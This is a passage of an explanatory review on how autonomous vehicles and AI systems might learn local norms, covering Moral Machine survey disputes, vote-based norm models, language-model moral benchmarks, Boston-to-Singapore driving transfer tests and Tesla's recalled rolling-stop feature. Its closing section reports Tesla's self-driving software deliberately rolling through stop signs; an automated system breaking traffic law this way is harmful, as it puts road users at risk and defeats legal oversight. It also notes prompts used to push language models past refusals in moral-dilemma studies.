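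Countries differed more in how far acceptance fell from one problem to the next. The drop from Switch to Loop varied less among countries with larger samples, as it would if chance caused much of the variation. But the drop from Loop to Footbridge varied more among those countries, which suggests that people in different places really disagree about pushing someone. A system that learned only the order of the three problems could be used across these countries unchanged, but one that learned to do whatever most people accept could not, because average support for pushing is so close to half that the majority view will differ from country to country.

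Acceptance of sacrifice was higher in countries with more *relational mobility*, meaning that people can easily find new friends and partners. The correlations were between 0.56 and 0.67, and they remained after the researchers controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity. They suggest that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which does more harm where friends are hard to replace. This is plausible, but the evidence that people distrust those who endorse sacrifice comes only from Western countries with high relational mobility.

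The study also shows the danger of using one country to represent a region. Earlier research often compared the United States with China or Japan and concluded that Easterners accept sacrifice less than Westerners. Those comparisons probably exaggerated the difference, because Americans are among the most accepting of sacrifice in the West, and the Chinese and Japanese are among the least accepting of it in Asia.

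The respondents were again unrepresentative. Among the 20,000 or so who gave their details, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college.

### What happens when people can choose equality

In a Moral Machine dilemma about a man and a woman, respondents must choose which one dies. They can't answer that the car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this format makes people appear to want unequal treatment when most do not.

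Researchers randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two surveys. The first made respondents choose which of two groups to save, and its results closely resembled the Moral Machine's. The second added the option of treating both groups equally. In the first survey, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but in the second, 97.9% chose to treat them equally.

Respondents were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. If 87.7% of people would save women when forced to choose, and 97.9% would prefer equal treatment when allowed to, then at least 85.6% would do both (87.7 + 97.9 − 100). For nearly everyone, gender was only a tie-breaker. A forced-choice survey cannot distinguish a widely shared tie-breaker from a principle that most people want cars to follow.

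In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted to spare people who were crossing legally. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered age, gender and status.

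In their published reply, Awad and colleagues object that the first study used the word "kill" in the two unequal options but not in the equal one. The equal option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. They point out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions when the second study used less flattering wording.

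Unpublished data from the Moral Machine also include slider settings. After finishing a session, users could set a slider for each attribute, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common position for gender, fitness and status, even though the dilemmas had shown a clear preference for high-status people. On the sliders, users still favored humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally.

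The two sides therefore agree more than they appear to in their exchange. Neither has evidence that people want cars to consider gender, fitness or status when equality is an option. They disagree mainly about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted children and the elderly treated equally, whereas the slider responses leaned toward the young. The slider responses are weaker evidence than they appear, because each slider started at a position estimated from the user's forced choices. Someone who had just chosen to save several children would find the slider already on the children's side.

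Awad and colleagues also argue that anyone who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it when answering. But if 80% of people had done so, deciding on other grounds or at random, the effect of age would be only 0.20 even if the other 20% always saved the young. The Moral Machine measured an effect of 0.49. Unless Moral Machine users care about age far more than Bigman and Gray's respondents do, many people who want equal treatment must still favor the young when forced to choose.

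Bigman and Gray tested only Americans and Britons. Until someone gives respondents in Japan or Mexico the option to treat everyone equally, it will remain unclear whether national differences in the Moral Machine reflect what people want from cars or just how they choose when they have no preference but must pick a side.

### Whether a preference about a crash is a norm

If a norm is something that people follow and expect others to follow, most Moral Machine answers do not describe norms. Pedestrians do not expect cars to spare athletes over other people, and drivers do not learn from others how to choose between an executive and a homeless person. Drivers and pedestrians do rely on most of the norms in the earlier sections.

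Survey answers might describe what people would blame a manufacturer for, and Awad and colleagues defend collecting them for this reason. Nobody knows how often such dilemmas occur, partly because drivers who die in crashes can't report whether they had a choice. But the researchers argue that society should agree on an answer in advance even if the dilemmas are rare, because people will not buy or tolerate self-driving cars whose choices offend them. The researchers expect a strong backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices a child.

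This is a reasonable argument for consulting the public, but a weaker one for programming its answers into a car. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that utilities inferred from the Moral Machine measure only what people prefer, and people can prefer things for reasons that have nothing to do with ethics. Some official rules forbid weighing lives by personal features, whatever the public prefers. The dilemmas also assume that the car knows everyone's age and exactly who will die, which Awad and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They add in their manuscript that opinions may change once real cars have killed real people.

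The survey measures how willing people are to sacrifice a pedestrian who crosses illegally. The answers are also easy to mistake for evidence of how many pedestrians cross illegally, which the survey does not measure. For everyday driving, Pelé and colleagues' counts are more useful than the survey's 40 million answers about crashes.

### Turning answers into norm models

Two teams that included creators of the Moral Machine have nevertheless built norm models from its data. The teams handle differences between people in opposite ways.

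#### Letting models of people vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, propose four steps:

1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine users, about 14 each.
2. Learn a model of each person's preferences, which can also score outcomes that the person never saw.
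3. Merge all these models into one summary model.
4. In an emergency, use the summary to work out how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule. The car does this only if it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

In Noothigattu and colleagues' implementation, each outcome $x$ has an average score $\mu_x$, and a voter's view of it varies randomly around that score. The probability that a voter prefers $x$ to $y$ is $\Phi(\mu_x - \mu_y)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They prove that, in such a model, the outcome with the highest average score wins or ties for first under all the common voting rules they consider. The car can therefore pick the outcome with the highest score without holding an election or choosing a voting rule.

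This makes the system fast, but it hides disagreement between countries. Suppose an outcome scores 1 for each person saved, plus a bonus for each child. Saving two elderly people then scores 2. In country A the child bonus is 0.8, so saving one child scores 1.8 and the car should save the elderly pair. In country B the bonus is 1.3, so saving the child scores 2.3 and the car should save the child. If 80% of the voters live in A and the summary averages everyone's weights, the bonus is 0.9 and saving the child scores 1.9. The car then saves the elderly pair in both countries, because A's voters outnumber B's.

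The system would apply the same 0.9 bonus in a country missing from the data, without indicating that nobody from that country had voted. Its answer would be right only if that country happened to agree with the majority.

Respondents can also manipulate surveys on open websites. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), a follow-up, shows that many voting rules work well with this approach but leaves open how to stop people from lying about their preferences or voting several times. This could matter a great deal for a small country. If 101 honest respondents produce an age effect of 0.49, 20 more who always save the elderly would reduce it to about 0.24.

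#### Borrowing from the group

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, keep individuals and their group separate. They first break characters down into features, so that an elderly man counts as both old and male. Each person $i$ has a list of weights $w_i$, one for each feature, and the value $u$ of an outcome is the sum of the weights of everything it saves. The probability of choosing to swerve is

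$$P(\text{swerve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_{\text{swerve}} - u_{\text{stay}})}}$$

A person who values the two outcomes equally swerves half the time, and the probability approaches 1 as swerving becomes more valuable. (Adding up weights like this is itself an assumption. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) compares a similar model of Moral Machine choices with one based on moral rules and with a hybrid of the two.)

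Thirteen answers are too few to estimate all of a person's weights reliably. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that each person's weights are drawn from a distribution around the group's average:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

Here $w^g$ contains the group's average weights, which serve as its norm, and $\Sigma^g$ describes how much members differ and which weights tend to vary together. For example, someone who values babies highly probably values pregnant women highly too.

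A simplified calculation with one weight shows how an individual's estimate borrows from the group. Suppose the group's average weight on youth is 0.8 and members vary around it with a variance of 0.25. One member's own answers suggest a weight of 2.0, but there are so few of them that this estimate has an error variance of 0.75. The model trusts each source in inverse proportion to its variance, so the group counts three times as much as the member's own answers:

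$$0.25 \times 2.0 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 1.1$$

The predicted chance that this person swerves to save one young character, when nothing else differs, is then 75%, compared with 88% from the person's answers alone. As the person answers more dilemmas, the error shrinks and the group affects the prediction less.

Kim and colleagues tested the model by training it on people's first eight answers and predicting their next five. Accuracy improved as the number of people grew from 4 to 128. A version that treated each person separately did not improve, since it learned nothing about one person from another. But the researchers drew these people from the whole website and treated them as a single group, so the test shows that sharing information between people helps, but not that countries are the right groups to share it within. They also fitted the model to 99 people from Denmark, but only as an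 illustration.

Unlike the voting system, this model predicts 50% for every dilemma in a country with no data, even for five people against one dog, because it starts by assuming that the group's average weights are centered on zero. That prediction is useless as a guide to action, but it does signal that the model has no information about the country. Data from Denmark would not improve its predictions for Norway, because the model has no level above the group to connect them.

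The obvious fix is to add such a level and treat countries as draws from a worldwide distribution. The estimate for a country with no data would then start from the world average, with uncertainty that reflects how much countries differ. For age, the estimated effect would be about 0.5, and probably between 0.4 and 0.6. Guessing from similar cultures would not narrow this range much. In Awad and colleagues' data on 65 countries, cultural and geographic distance from the United States together explained only 18% of the variation in how much countries' moral preferences differed from American ones.

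### Comparing language models with countries

Researchers now put the same dilemmas to large language models, which already control some robots. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses national results as its benchmark. It replaces the fatal crashes with high-stakes but non-fatal robot dilemmas, and takes human scores for four countries from the Moral Machine's public website:

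| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many over few | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| High over low status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

These scores are easy to misread because the website rescales each preference across 117 countries, giving 0 to the country where it is weakest and 1 to the country where it is strongest. Japan's 0.00 means that its preference for saving more lives is the weakest of the 117, not that Japanese people are indifferent to numbers. On the original scale, the countries with the weakest preference score about 0.4, so Japanese respondents still save the larger group about 70% of the time. The American score of 0.68 corresponds to about 77%. A robot that treated the rescaled score as the strength of the preference would ignore the number of lives at stake in Japan, even though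 respondents there usually chose to save the larger group.

The benchmark also assumes that preferences about who should die carry over to decisions in which nobody dies. Someone who would save a child over an elderly person in a crash may still want a robot to help the elderly person first when both have fallen. Testing this assumption would require asking people in each country about the robot dilemmas.

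Other studies compare models with people in general. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models come closer to human preferences, following a power law in which each doubling in size shrinks the remaining gap by about the same proportion. Larger models may not suit every country better, however. A model that exactly matched a worldwide age effect of 0.5 would still be off by 0.1 in a country at 0.4 and in one at 0.6, and further scaling toward the average would not reduce either error.

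*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trains models on particular sets of preferences and compares their choices with pooled human answers. In initial tests, the models often refused to answer because of their safety training. Using prompts designed to get an answer leaves those refusals out of the comparison. This repeats the problem Bigman and Gray found with people, because the model has to choose a victim even if it would normally refuse.

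*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) examines how a model answers in the role of a particular kind of person. Asking a model to answer as someone from Japan would be an easy substitute for a missing national sample, but a developer would need answers from people in Japan to check the result.

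## Testing the unchanged model in the new place

Surveys and field counts describe how two populations differ, but they don't show how a particular model will behave in the new one. To find out, a developer can run the model there unchanged, with no local training, which researchers call *zero-shot transfer*. The safe place to start is a simulator loaded with a map of the target city and recordings of its traffic.

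The failure rate from this test means little on its own. A model that fails in half of the test scenes may fail just as often in the place where it was trained. The scenes may be hard for any driver, or the simulator may record failures wrongly, for instance by counting good driving as leaving the road because a curb is misplaced on the map.

### What to compare the moved model with

Two comparisons help to separate these explanations. One is with a model of the same design, trained on the same amount of data from the target city. The other is with local people, whose recorded driving the tester replays through the same simulator and scores in the same way. If $S$ is the share of cases in which a driver succeeds, then

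$$1 - S_{\text{moved}} = (1 - S_{\text{people}}) + (S_{\text{people}} - S_{\text{local}}) + (S_{\text{local}} - S_{\text{moved}})$$

The left side is the moved model's failure rate. On the right, $1 - S_{\text{people}}$ is the part that even replayed local drivers can't avoid, so it reflects the test. The second term, $S_{\text{people}} - S_{\text{local}}$, is how far the learning method falls short of the people it copies, even when those people are local. Only $S_{\text{local}} - S_{\text{moved}}$ is the loss caused by moving the model. If the local model had ten times as much training data as the moved one, that difference would also include the benefit of the extra data.

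*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares performance in a new place with performance at home, but not with that of a locally trained model. It tests SparseDrive, a system that plans a path directly from sensor data. Trained on Boston alone, SparseDrive had a collision rate of 0.01% there. In three districts of Singapore, the rate was 0.10% (Queenstown), 0.45% (One-North) and 0.51% (Holland Village). Without a locally trained version, we can't tell whether Holland Village is a bad match for habits learned in Boston or just a harder place to drive. Because the rate varies fivefold between districts, a test in one of them is also a poor guide to Singapore as a whole.

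The size of the drop also depends on the training method. *RoCA* (2025) compares two Boston-trained models in Singapore without adapting either, and one collided less than half as often as the other.

The tester also has to choose what controls the other cars in the simulation. If copies of the moved model control them, they share its habits, so the test can miss conflicts between those habits and local driving. Cars replayed from local recordings show local habits but don't react to the model, so a car whose driver would have braked for a merging car hits it instead. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses simulated drivers with adjustable styles, including aggressive ones who go faster and overtake more. A developer could tune such drivers to match recordings from the target city.

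### From Boston to Singapore

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* includes both comparisons. The researchers used nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving from three American cities and Singapore, cut into 9-second scenarios. They trained a policy to imitate drivers in 3,200 Boston scenarios and tested it on 800 from Singapore. A car succeeded if it came within 2 meters of its goal before time ran out.

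| Driver | Reached the goal in Singapore |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 4.3% |
| Constant velocity | 19.5% |
| Policy cloned from Boston drivers | 42.3% |
| Policy cloned from Singapore drivers | 55.5% |
| Replayed Singapore drivers | 88.3% |

The replayed drivers fall short of 100% because their paths are rounded to the movements a policy can choose. Every tenth of a second, a policy picks one of 256 values each for forward movement, sideways movement and rotation. The small rounding errors can add up until the car misses its goal. Replays without rounding always succeeded.

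Of the Boston policy's 57.7% failure rate, therefore, about 12 percentage points come from rounding, 33 from the weakness of imitation, and 13 from moving. The move accounts for less than a quarter of the failures. The researchers attribute the local policy's modest result to the small training set, since cloning usually needs far more than 3,200 scenarios. A developer who saw only the 42% success rate might blame Singapore's driving culture for a failure rate that would have been high anyway.

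The Boston policy still lost more than a third of the benefit of imitation when it was moved to Singapore. A car that just keeps its speed and direction reached the goal there 19.5% of the time. Cloning Singapore drivers added 36 points to that, while cloning Boston drivers added only 23. The loss was larger in the opposite direction. In Boston, the Singapore policy succeeded 36.7% of the time and the Boston policy 55.8%, a difference of 19 points.

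### How the moved cars failed

The researchers sorted the failures by what happened to the car along the way:

| What happened | Boston policy in Singapore | Singapore policy in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Collided | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Left the road and collided | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Neither (ran out of time) | 20.5% | 33.3% |
| All failures | 57.7% | 63.3% |

In Singapore, most of the failed cars had left the road. In one case, two cars drifted off the road within 2.4 seconds on a street with narrower lanes than Boston's. This looks like input shift, because drivers in both cities want to stay on the road and the policy had been trained on too few narrow lanes to manage it.

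A timeout is harder to interpret. The unrounded replays reached every goal in time, so a car that timed out was slower than the local driver or went somewhere else. It may have waited for a longer gap than local drivers need, which would be norm shift, or it may have got stuck behind a parked van. Nine seconds is too short to tell which. The patient agent in the earlier junction example, which waits 48 seconds on average, would also count only as a timeout.

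The table's low collision figure leaves out some crashes, because the simulator lets a car carry on after hitting another and counts it as a success if it still reaches its goal. Cars also had few others to hit, since the typical Singapore test scene had three vehicles, about half of them stationary. In the main test, the policy drove all the moving vehicles. The result is therefore very weak evidence of how driving norms learned in Boston would work among Singapore drivers.

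The researchers also ran a version in which one car followed the policy and the others replayed their recordings. Policies they had adapted to the target city reached their goals less often in this version than among copies of themselves. The researchers suggest that maneuvers such as merging had relied on the other car making room.

The failure table has no column for the locally trained policies, so it doesn't show which kinds of failure the move added. A developer repeating the test should include one.

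### Cars that kept left in Boston

Some scenes show the effect of a home convention more clearly. In one Boston scene, the policy trained in Singapore controlled four cars on a curving road and steered them toward the left, as it would have in Singapore. One drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By 6.1 seconds, two cars had left the road. Three of the four eventually collided, and none reached its goal. Boston-trained cars in Singapore made the opposite mistake, drifting to the right into oncoming traffic.

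This is norm shift in a coordination convention, but it explains less of the trouble between the two cities than a viewer of the clip would assume. Flipping the target city's map, so that its traffic kept to the side the policy had learned, raised success only from 42.3% to 44.0% for the Boston policy in Singapore, and from 36.7% to 38.2% for the Singapore policy in Boston. If the side of the road were the main problem, both figures should have risen to around 55%.

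The researchers conclude that road shapes, junction layouts, lane widths and traffic density matter more than which side of the road traffic uses. When they moved a policy from Boston to Pittsburgh, where traffic also keeps right, they found about as much room for improvement as when they moved one between places that drive on opposite sides.

Even so, a rare cause of failure can be the most urgent to fix. Driving on the wrong side of the road can kill someone, so it is more serious than timing out, which is a nuisance.

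### What the realism score rewards and misses

A driving policy can reach its goal without driving like local people, so researchers often measure how closely the two match with a *realism score* from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark for simulated traffic. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains that the policy drives the same recorded scenario 32 times, with some randomness, and the evaluator then estimates how probable the real driver's behavior is, based on those runs.

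Take speed as an example. At each moment $t$, the evaluator sorts the 32 simulated speeds into bins and finds the share $q_t$ that fall into the same bin as the real driver's speed. (A small correction keeps $q_t$ above zero.) The score for speed over $T$ moments is

$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q_t\right)$$

If 16 of the 32 runs match the driver at one moment and 4 match at the next, the shares are 0.5 and 0.125, and the score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.125} = 0.25$.

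*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* takes a weighted average of nine such scores. Four cover speed, turning and how quickly each changes. Three cover distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and collisions. The other two cover distance to the road edge and leaving the road. Collisions and leaving the road count double, so they make up 4/11 of the total weight.

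Scores are comparable only within a city, since unrounded replays of real drivers scored 0.858 in Singapore and 0.831 in Boston. Score differences between policies also tend to look small. In Singapore, the Boston policy scored 0.680 and the Singapore policy 0.701, although one reached its goal 13 percentage points more often than the other. Even driving at a constant velocity scored 0.615.

The score rewards similarity to what one driver happened to do. *SPACeR* (2025) describes a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a parking lot, while the simulated car stayed on the road and went straight. The simulated car got a low map score even though its driving was acceptable.

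Safer driving can also lower the score. Some recordings show collisions or cars off the road, though many of these are probably labeling errors. If a simulated car never collides in such a scene, the recorded collision looks improbable and the policy loses points. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites a calculation that a policy that drove exactly like humans, but never collided or left the road, would score 0.72, compared with 0.82 for one that reproduced the recorded collision rate.

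The same thing can happen with real local habits. In the junction example, local drivers who enter on 3-second gaps would pass closer to other cars than the patient agent does in any of its 32 runs. The agent would therefore score lower, even if its choice is safer. The score measures how closely the agent matches local drivers, so a developer still has to decide whether matching them is desirable.

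In several results, the model that scored higher on realism was less safe. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), an imitation model got the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more and completed fewer tasks than policies that had practiced in simulation. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a collision rate of 0.006 for a policy trained without human examples and 0.060 for the best imitation model. The imitation model still scored higher on realism, 0.766 compared with 0.740, mainly because its speeds, accelerations and positions on the road were closer to the recordings.

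The score also leaves out anything that doesn't show up in a car's path. A honk, a turn signal or a wave to let someone through counts only if it changes how somebody moves. The 2025 version added traffic-light violations to the score. In the earlier nine-part version, a car that turned right on red where that is illegal would not lose points for breaking the law.

A developer who cares about a particular norm should therefore count the behavior directly, much as Pelé and colleagues counted people crossing on red. To test the norm for entering a main road, the developer would find recorded scenes with gaps of 3 to 4 seconds and compare how often local drivers and the moved model take those gaps.

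### Following lanes instead of copying people

A cloned policy can learn the wrong rule with no sign of it in the home data. In Boston, "keep right" and "go the way your lane runs" lead to the same action in almost every recording, so the recordings give little evidence of which rule a policy should learn. The rules conflict in Singapore, where a policy that learned to keep right will steer into oncoming traffic.

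Wu and colleagues trained policies without imitating anyone's behavior. They used *self-play*, in which a policy practices in simulation against copies of itself. They took only the road maps from recordings and placed road users on them at random. The policies earned rewards for reaching goals and lost them for colliding, leaving the road or pointing away from their lane's direction of travel, among other things.

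They trained one policy on each of five sets of maps and tested all five policies, unchanged, in several places. In Singapore, the policy trained only on nuPlan's American cities scored 0.747 for realism, and the policy trained on all of nuPlan, including Singapore, scored 0.748. One trained on Waymo's maps, where traffic keeps right as it does in nuPlan's American cities, scored slightly higher than both, at 0.753.

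Wu and colleagues call this left-hand driving emergent because nobody told the policies to keep left. But each policy observes which way the nearby lanes run, and the penalty for pointing the wrong way applies in any country. A policy that has learned to follow lanes will therefore keep left in Singapore, where the lanes run on the left. This suggests that a convention recorded in the map can carry over without any local drivers to copy. It isn't evidence that informal practices carry over, such as how long to wait before pulling out, because maps don't record them.

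The small difference between 0.747 and 0.748 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each figure averages only about 100 scenarios, and across all the test locations the five policies' average realism ranged only from 0.720 to 0.731, although one of them had trained on just five synthetic towns. Either the training maps hardly matter, or the realism score is too coarse to detect their effect. A separate safety score also varied little, from 0.722 to 0.740, which supports the first explanation. But the other cars in that test replayed recordings, so it too is weak evidence of how local drivers would respond.

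The two studies differ in much more than whether the policy copied people. The cloned Boston policy learned from 3,200 scenarios, while Wu and colleagues could take maps from about 262,000 scenarios in nuPlan alone. Their transfer test measured realism and safety rather than how often cars reached their goals, so it has no figure to compare with the 42%.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* gives some evidence that self-play alone isn't enough for a policy to transfer well. One of its comparison policies was trained to copy Boston drivers, trained further by self-play in Boston, and then moved to Singapore unchanged. It did better there than a policy trained only by copying, but far worse than policies trained by self-play on Singapore's map. Its reward covered goals, collisions and leaving the road, but not lane direction, and a penalty kept it close to the cloned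 Boston policy. Any of these differences could explain why it transferred less well than Wu and colleagues' policies. Wu and colleagues credit their result to varying the rewards and the cars' handling during training, but their transfer test doesn't isolate the effect of either. A fairer test of copying would clone human drivers with the same lane information and the same number of scenes, then move that policy to Singapore.

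### A model trained on Chinese driving videos

Both of those studies give the policy a clean map and the exact position of every car. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot-Bench*, instead tested a model that works from video. Their dataset, ScenePilot-4K, contains 3,847 hours of driving filmed from inside cars in 63 countries and regions, collected from YouTube and Bilibili. They trained a small vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, on 200,000 samples from China. They then tested it on 100,000 samples from each of four other regions:

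| Ability (score out of 100) | Europe | Japan and Korea | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the scene | 92.6 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 92.0 |
| Classifying the risk as low, medium or high | 75.3 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 70.1 |
| Naming the type of road user | 83.4 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 83.1 |
| Predicting the car's path | 75.3 | 75.4 | 81.2 | 84.7 |
| Predicting the driver's next action | 12.7 | 12.8 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

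Describing scenes and recognizing road users worked well everywhere. The descriptions cover things like the weather, the time of day and the number of lanes, which mean much the same in any country. The researchers calculated the path score by rescaling the errors using the results of baseline models, so it is not a percentage of correct answers.

Next-action predictions were poor everywhere. The model had to predict whether the driver would accelerate, brake or hold speed, and whether the car would turn left, turn right or go straight. If both parts must be right, random guessing among the nine combinations would succeed 11% of the time. A reference model trained on clips from around the world scored 29.5.

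Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that choosing actions depends more on local traffic conventions than short-range path prediction does. This is plausible, but their results also fit other explanations. If unfamiliar conventions were the main problem, the model should have scored lowest in Japan and Korea, since Japan drives on the left, but it scored highest there of the four regions. In a separate test, a model trained only on data from countries that drive on the right scored 11.0 in countries that drive on the left, which is hardly lower.

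The labels may be part of the problem. A driver counts as accelerating above 0.15 meters per second squared, a rate that changes the car's speed by less than 2 km/h over three seconds. The researchers had no sensor data and reconstructed each car's motion from the video, so many labels near that threshold could be wrong. Noisy labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because the worldwide model did much better with labels made the same way.

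The study reports no score for the Chinese-trained model on new clips from China. That score would show how much of the 17-point gap between the two models comes from moving the Chinese-trained model to another country, and how much would have appeared even on clips from China.

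## Deciding which local practices to follow

A simulator test can show that a car moved to a new area waits for longer gaps than local drivers do, or stops where they roll through, but not whether the car should change. There are three main views on how to decide which local practices it should adopt. The *local-values view* is that a system should adopt the values of the community it works in. The *core-standards view* is that some standards hold everywhere and local custom fills in the rest. The *law-only view* is that the system should obey written law and not follow local custom.

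### The case for each view

Oliveira and colleagues defend the local-values view by comparing machines with children, who learn what their culture expects by watching and joining in. They doubt that anyone can write a universal moral code, because cultures define morality differently and even people struggle to appreciate values they did not grow up with. A system that keeps learning would also adapt when a community's values change.

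In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) draw on political theory to reach a similar position. They argue that each culture has its own detailed morality, not built on a shared core that engineers could extract. People feel a breach of a purely local rule as strongly as a breach of one that every culture shares, and often can't tell the two kinds of rule apart. A single standard for all communities would therefore be reduced to what they have in common and would satisfy none of them. Leibo and colleagues prefer many systems, each customized by its users.

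That works better for chatbots, their main subject, than for cars, because someone who dislikes one chatbot's manners can use another, but a pedestrian can't choose which cars they meet. The kitchen experiment doesn't test the hard cases either. Oliveira and colleagues picked altruism, which they describe as desirable in all cultures, so neither group had a norm that an outsider would want a machine to refuse.

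The core-standards view is meant for those cases. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote the best-known version for cars. Its ninth rule strictly prohibits choosing between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The commission based this on human dignity, citing a 2006 judgment of Germany's constitutional court that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments.

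Under the same rule, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable if it lowers everyone's risk equally. The commission compares this with vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. Suppose a car must hit either a group of five or one person standing alone, and each of the six is equally likely to be the one alone. Each person's chance of being hit is 5/6 if the car hits the group and 1/6 if it hits the person alone, so all six are safer if the car is programmed to hit the person alone.

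Now suppose the car must hit either a young person or an old one, killing whoever it hits. Tossing a coin gives each a 1/2 risk of death. A rule that favors the young lowers the young person's risk to 0 and raises the old person's to 1, without reducing the number of deaths.

The age preference might treat people equally over a whole lifetime, since everyone who is old was once young, but not people who are already old when the cars arrive. This argument can't justify a preference based on gender. The commission's members could not reach a consensus on whether a car should save as many people as possible when several are already in imminent danger.

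Bigman and Gray point out that the US Constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also express a commitment to equal treatment, so this commitment isn't peculiar to Germany. They also argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white victims, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean people want to share the road with racist cars. This is the best argument against a pure local-values view, which has no principled reason to discard such a result.

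Leibo and colleagues would answer that even rules that look universal usually belong to a particular culture. But they concede that communities have considered terrible things, including slavery, appropriate. A developer who accepts this needs a standard for refusing local norms, even if people disagree about where that standard comes from.

Supporters of the law-only view can say that the law is already a standard that anyone can read and campaign to change. Following the law also keeps companies from deciding which laws their cars will break. That matters more for software than for a human driver, because every car in the fleet repeats an engineer's decision.

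The law is an incomplete guide to local practice. In the simulated junction described earlier, an agent that obeyed every written rule still drove unlike any of the demonstrators. Legislatures can't write down the norms that Leibo and colleagues call *implicit*, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, because nobody can state them precisely in words.

### What people do and what they approve of

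All the driving data in the earlier sections records what people do. One objection to learning norms from such data is that people often do things that they and their neighbors disapprove of.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish conventions from norms. A *convention* is a pattern of behavior that people repeat because of precedent. A *norm* also requires a pattern of approving of the behavior or disapproving of its opposite, shared widely enough to operate among strangers. These reactions can range from a frown to a fine. By this definition, a model trained to imitate traffic recordings has learned habits, but the recordings alone don't establish which of those habits are norms.

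Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't show whether a common behavior is a norm. If most drivers speed past a school, the algorithm will infer that they value getting past it quickly, and that may be true. But this is only the drivers' reward, which doesn't include what the children's parents think. To find out whether speeding there is a norm, a researcher would have to record how people react to it, or ask them.

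People's survey choices can also differ from what they approve of. Moral Machine users tended to save high-status characters, but favored equal treatment when they could indicate their preference on a slider. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices may show an implicit bias, and that users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

People's approval of a practice also isn't enough to justify following it. Leibo and colleagues cite research showing that women volunteer for, and are asked to do, more than their share of unrewarding tasks. This is unfair even if people consider it appropriate. They also note that a norm against discussing politics can hide how unpopular an authoritarian regime is, so public approval may not reflect people's private views.

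### Tesla's rolling stops

Law and common practice can diverge widely at stop signs. In October 2020, Tesla gave some customers a test version of Full Self-Driving that let their cars roll through stop signs at certain junctions. The system steers and brakes, but a driver must watch the road.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, lists the conditions under which a Tesla could roll through a junction without fully stopping. The driver had to have the function switched on. The junction had to have stop signs on every approach, good visibility, and speed limits of 30 mph or less. The car had to be moving at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h), with no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop.

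Tesla met with the regulator twice in January 2022. The day after the second meeting, it decided to recall all 53,822 affected cars by sending them an update that turned off the rolling-stop function. Krisher reported for the Associated Press that police in most states ticket drivers for disregarding stop signs. A spokesman for the states' highway safety offices knew of no state that allows rolling stops.

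Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the feature. According to The Next Web, he wrote that the car simply slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear. According to the filing, the feature allowed speeds of up to 5.6 mph. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Courthouse News that this was "jogging speed" and that Tesla had shown itself willing to break the law intentionally. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argued in 4brad's *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* that forbidding rolling stops at empty intersections was "probably a terrible idea".

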